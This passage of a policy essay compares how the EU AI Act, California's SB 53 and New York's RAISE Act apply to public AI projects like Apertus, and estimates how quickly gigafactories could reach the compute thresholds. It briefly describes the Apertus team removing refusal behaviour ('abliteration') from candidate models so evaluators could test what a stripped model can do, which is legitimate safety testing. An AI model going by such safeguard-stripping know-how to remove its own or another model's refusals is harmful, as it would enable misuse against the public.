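The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. It gave the first Apertus an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, the highest marks of any summary it had assessed at the time. The grades for the update fell to C and C+, according to the lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), mainly because the team had ticked a box saying it used crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) but gave no details. This scrutiny is useful, and it came from a university rather than a regulator. However, the grades don't measure whether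 a model could help someone attack a power grid.

#### Tests that nobody required

The most important safety work on Apertus 1.5 was voluntary. Xu and colleagues describe a manual review of every release candidate, in which a single risk that was both likely and severe could block release. The team also made "abliterated" versions of each candidate, with the tendency to refuse removed, to find out what the model could do for someone who had stripped its safeguards. It gave outside evaluators access to these versions.

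This is close to what the Act requires of systemic-risk models, and the test without refusals suits an open model very well. However, the team chose the evaluators and kept the final decision. It doesn't publish its criteria because they could help attackers, but it offers the review report on request. The team could skip all this for Apertus 2 to meet a deadline without breaking any law, as long as the model stayed below the threshold and the Commission hadn't designated it.

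### California and New York look at revenue too

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers," whose models are trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as the model's languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and must not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. "Large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

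The civil penalties in SB 53 apply only to large developers. A new public laboratory funded by grants could therefore train a model as powerful as a leading company's, fail to report a serious incident and face no fine from the Attorney General.

The revenue test was presumably meant to exempt start-ups, but it could make a university a large developer even if its AI laboratory were tiny. The University of California, for example, takes in tens of billions of dollars a year, partly from its hospitals. It is unclear whether the university counts as a developer at all. SB 53 applies to a "person" but doesn't define the word, and California courts have sometimes held that "person" in other statutes excludes public bodies.

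New York's law has the same two thresholds but is much clearer about public projects. The New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, one of two matching bills that set the law's final wording, defines a person by listing private bodies, ending with "any other nongovernmental organization", much as California's vetoed SB 1047 did. A state agency therefore seems to be outside the law.

The New York Legislature's *S. 8828* contains the same exemptions as its twin:

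- Accredited colleges and universities in New York State are exempt when they do academic research on AI models.
- Empire AI, the state-funded computing partnership, is exempt altogether.

New York's law exempts Empire AI, the only public AI project that any of the three laws mentions in its rules for developers. The exemption has little effect while Empire AI only provides computing power, since the law regulates developers, but it would matter a great deal if Empire AI trained a frontier model of its own. A company that trained a frontier model on Empire AI's machines would still have to follow the law.

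The university exemption is easier to defend, because researchers who retrain a powerful model to study its faults shouldn't have to file the same documents as a company selling it to millions of people. But "academic research" could also cover training a new frontier model and publishing its weights, which is far riskier. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 has no such exemption.

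Neither state law would do much to regulate the kind of federal laboratory Sitaraman and Pascal want. States generally can't regulate the federal government, and both laws also exclude its "lawful activity" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. Congress could write a rule for federal models, but the main checks in the draft federal legislation of June 2026 were aimed at private companies.

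### How quickly a gigafactory could reach the thresholds

Apertus took months to train on part of a shared supercomputer. An EU gigafactory could do the same amount of work in days. *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on a project to build "sovereign" AI, uses a standard formula for training compute:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's top speed and U is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. A medium gigafactory at full size would have 75,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. Running at 40 percent of that speed, it would reach the EU's threshold in 10^25 ÷ (75,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 333,000 seconds, or just under four days.

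| Centre | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, phase 1 | 25,000 | 12 days | 116 days |
| Large, phase 1 | 40,000 | 7 days | 72 days |
| Medium, phase 2 | 75,000 | 4 days | 39 days |
| Large, phase 2 | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

These times are probably a little optimistic. Xu and colleagues achieved only 20 to 33 percent of the chips' nominal speed when they trained the larger Apertus 1.5, partly because of a power limit on their machines. At 25 percent, a medium centre at full size would need about six days to reach 10^25 and two months to reach 10^26, which is still a short time for a centre that will operate for years.

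#### What binds the owner of the computers

These three laws impose almost no duties based on ownership alone. The EU's duties fall on the company that trains a model, not on the consortium that rents it the chips. The American position is similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says companies that only host others' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act.

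A consortium would take on a developer's duties under the AI Act if it trained a model itself, or had one trained and offered it under its own name. It could also take on those duties by heavily modifying someone else's model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold for such a modification at a third of the computing power used to train the original. A centre that lightly adapted an open model for town halls would be well below that.

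A gigafactory's contract will add the screening of users, but that doesn't require the owner to find out whether a customer's model is dangerous.

Some campaigners want to regulate computing clusters directly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, several of which limit a cluster's speed. Miotti's proposal would require licensing or monitoring above 10^17 FLOP per second and ban clusters above 10^19, which would make even the smallest planned gigafactory, at 2.5 × 10^19, illegal. Aguirre's would start regulating at 10^18 and ban clusters above 10^20, about the speed of a large gigafactory at full size. No government has adopted either proposal's limits, and the EU is unlikely to ban the gigafactories, since it is funding them.

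A much milder rule would be worth having, one that requires data centre owners to tell the Commission whenever a single customer books enough computing time to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The threshold currently depends on developers adding up and reporting their own computing power, but data centre owners already know two of the four numbers in the formula because they bill customers for chips and hours. Passing the threshold would take about 7 million chip-hours at 40 percent use, so the rule would affect few customers, and it would reveal nothing about their data. A customer could evade it by splitting the work between several centres, but the European authorities could compare the centres' reports.

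### Should the law spare small public models?

The case for exempting public models from these laws is currently strong. Xu and colleagues say that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited ability, not its alignment. The paperwork required for a systemic-risk model would also take staff time from a small public project, possibly including time for voluntary tests that do more for safety. California's legislators similarly said they set their threshold to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

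However, training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take 10^24 in another that uses more compute when answering, for example by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. None of the three laws sets a threshold for compute used in answering. Apertus 1.5 has an optional reasoning mode, which raises the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. A future public model could become considerably more dangerous while its training stayed below 10^25 FLOP.

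The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, but this only partly solves the problem. It would have to notice the danger first, and developers below the threshold don't have to send it any safety test results. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that new legislation may be needed then, but they gave no official the power to extend the law to such a model in the meantime.

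A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. The Thomson team calculated that its larger model had used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and concluded that the stricter EU duties didn't apply. That was far below the threshold, but Apertus could be close to it after another update or two. Apertus's developers might then prefer a slightly weaker model to an annual round of evaluations and incident reports. This would do no harm if they kept up their own tests.

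Large public AI projects in Europe would therefore face outside checks, which mostly answers the objection that they would grow without them. A CERN for AI with 200,000 chips could pass 10^25 FLOP in about a day and a half, and the AI Act would apply to it as fully as it does to OpenAI. The laboratory would still run most of the tests itself, and it wouldn't need official approval under the Act before releasing a model. But the Commission could demand documents, evaluate the model and order the laboratory to withdraw it from the market. Withdrawal would do little once the model's weights were openly published, so the Commission would need to act before then.

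The objection is much more serious in the United States. A public laboratory in New York could pass 10^26 FLOP and remain exempt, and one in California might be able to argue that it isn't a "person". It is hard to see a safety reason for this, especially since a state university might be more likely than a company to publish its model weights.

Legislators could fix the exemptions without lowering the thresholds. New York could keep its exemption for studying existing models but end it when a university or Empire AI releases a frontier model to the public. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and it could recommend that "frontier developer" include public bodies. It must consult academics and government entities, the two groups that would gain a new duty under that change.

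Funders are better placed than legislators to act on models below the thresholds. A supercomputing centre could require projects that use its computing time to carry out the review that the Apertus team did voluntarily. This would add no duties for the thousands of small developers who have no public money.
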